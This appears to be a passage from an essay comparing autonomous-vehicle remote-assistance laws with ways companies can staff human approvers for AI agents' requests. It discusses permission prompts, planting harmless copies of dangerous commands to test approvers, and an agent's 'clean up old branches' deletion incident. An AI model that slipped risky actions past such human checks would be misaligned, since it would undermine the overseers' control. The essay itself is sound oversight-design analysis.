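SB 1246, the bill that SEIU sponsored, was stricter at first. According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an earlier version would have required both remote drivers and remote assistants to be in the United States and hold a California licence. Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that the two jobs are very different, and called the licence rule "an arbitrary geography-based restriction". The committee's analysis also said that remote assistants shouldn't need a US licence. It warned that the rule would shut out Americans in other states, because only California residents can get a California licence, and that the US Supreme Court has generally been sceptical of such residency requirements.

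SB 1246 became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2028. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), its location and licence rules now cover only remote drivers. In the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, the bill's author says it puts "real accountability behind the promise of autonomous technology". But Waymo says it has no remote drivers, so the location rule may not affect any of its advisors. If a court or regulator accepted Koopman's argument that naming the colour of a traffic light is driving, the same rules would apply to many of them.

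A federal bill would go further towards closing that gap, though only for trucks and other commercial motor vehicles. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, explain that the BUILD America 250 Act would require remote drivers and dispatchers to be in the United States, as well as any remote assistants who perform "covered aspects" of the driving task. Despite the title, only a House committee had voted for the bill, by 62 to 2 in May. It had not become law by November, when Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, urged the next Congress to abandon it.

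Senator Edward J. Markey's own proposal seems to have made less progress. In March 2026, his office said he would soon introduce a bill setting standards for advisors' location, qualifications and network delay, and imposing reporting duties on companies. There seems to be no public record that he has done so. In February, his office noted that Florida was the only state requiring remote operators to be in the United States.

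### What could a company copy for AI agents?

Certification by request type would be the easiest practice to copy. A company could require people to pass a test on its refund rules before they approve refunds, and have its software send refund requests only to those who passed. This would help even where employees already answer agents' questions, because a programmer who is good at judging code may know little about refunds.

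Simulations with recorded events should also work for requests where the trainer knows the right answer. A trainer could replay the "clean up old branches" incident, then ask trainees what they would check before approving the deletion. But a replay of the head of finance deciding whether to honour a mistaken price would only show what that person chose, and a trainee who chose differently might have an equally good reason.

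The same problem limits scoring. For permission prompts, a company could occasionally plant a harmless copy of a dangerous command and record whether people refuse it, much as Anthropic did in its study. Someone who catches 90% of these would miss five or more out of 20 only about 4% of the time, so five misses would be a fairly good reason to offer more training. Planted requests would also make dangerous-looking commands more common, which may help people notice the real ones. But answering them takes time, and a busy manager will have less patience for this than someone whose job is answering requests.

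Removing people after a mistake suits a pool of answerers better than an owner. A company can stop a developer from approving commands on a live database, but it can't usefully stop its head of finance from making financial decisions. Instant removal may also discourage people from admitting mistakes that nobody else has noticed. Aurora tries to avoid this by banning retaliation against staff who report safety concerns.

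An outside auditor could check all of this, including whether the software blocks people without the right certificate. The auditor would need an agreed standard and should ask for error rates as well as training records.

### The owner, the pool and the specialist

An agent can send its question to the person who set the task, to a pool of trained strangers, or to whoever owns the system or decision the question is about.

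| Responder | Delay | Confidentiality | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who set the task | Hours, if they are away | Nobody new sees the data | Their own work only |
| Trained pool | Short, while the pool has people to spare | Strangers may see company or customer records | Whatever written rules allow |
| Owner of the system or decision | Hours, and longer if the agent picks the wrong person | Each owner sees their own part | Full, for that part |

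The person who set the task is the best choice when the agent needs to know what that person meant. A stranger, however well trained, cannot know whether "clean up old branches" included the ones on the shared server. Asking the person who set the task also exposes no data to anyone new. But they may be asleep, or may lack the knowledge or authority to answer.

A pool of people works best when a company gets many similar requests and has already decided how to handle them. Alibaba's freelancers on Taobao are one such pool, though they dealt only with standardised issues. For coding agents, Anthropic and OpenAI have turned to AI reviewers instead.

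Whether a pool is worthwhile depends partly on how long its rules take to write. If the head of finance spends three hours writing down how they judge mistaken prices, and each request would otherwise take them 15 minutes, they recover that time after 12 requests. In a one-off migration, they might never recover it. The rules also authorise people in the pool to make decisions. A freelancer may approve a $60 refund because someone senior has already decided that refunds below $100 are acceptable.

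Pools of remote staff also need spare people. The Assembly Committee on Transportation reports that during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, the city's dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Since July 2026, California has required companies to let emergency workers reach remote staff within 30 seconds. SB 1246 will also require enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that may run at once.

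An earlier version of that bill would have required one remote worker for every five robotaxis. A fleet of 3,000 would have needed 600 people on duty if every car were running, while Waymo had about 70. Supporters could cite research by Bogg and Birrell, in which people who watched automated vehicles continuously did best with five to seven and could cope with up to nine for a short time. With only three, they tended to mistake normal driving for a problem and intervene needlessly. Waymo's advisors, however, only answer requests. The committee recommended dropping the ratio, partly because the technology will keep changing. The same difference would matter to a company staffing a pool of people to help AI agents, because someone who answers occasional questions can cover far more agents than someone who watches each one work.

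Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle for AI agents than for robotaxis. A robotaxi's remote advisor mostly sees a public street. Zoox gives its advisors no access to riders' personal information, and once a session ends, May Mobility doesn't keep the raw data streamed to its advisors. But a stranger investigating the 55 special prices would have to read contracts and a salesperson's email. The agent could replace names with numbers and quote only the relevant sentences, but then the stranger would have to trust the agent to choose the right ones.

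Routing a question to the owner of the system or decision is the best option when authority matters, or when the answer is in one person's records. Its main drawback is delay. Suppose each person takes two hours to get to a request, and the agent has a 70% chance of picking the right one each time. On average, the right person would see it after nearly three hours. Some questions also have to wait for answers to others. For example, the head of finance can't sensibly decide whether to honour the special prices until sales has said how many there are and what they cost.

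A company can combine these arrangements by choosing who answers each request based on what the answer depends on. The agent should settle whatever it can check itself. A pool can take the requests that written rules cover, and the person who set the task can explain what they wanted. Decisions about other people's money or systems should go to their owners.

Each owner also needs a deputy who has access to the same records and permission to decide. Without one, a company's billing migration could stall because its head of finance is on holiday.
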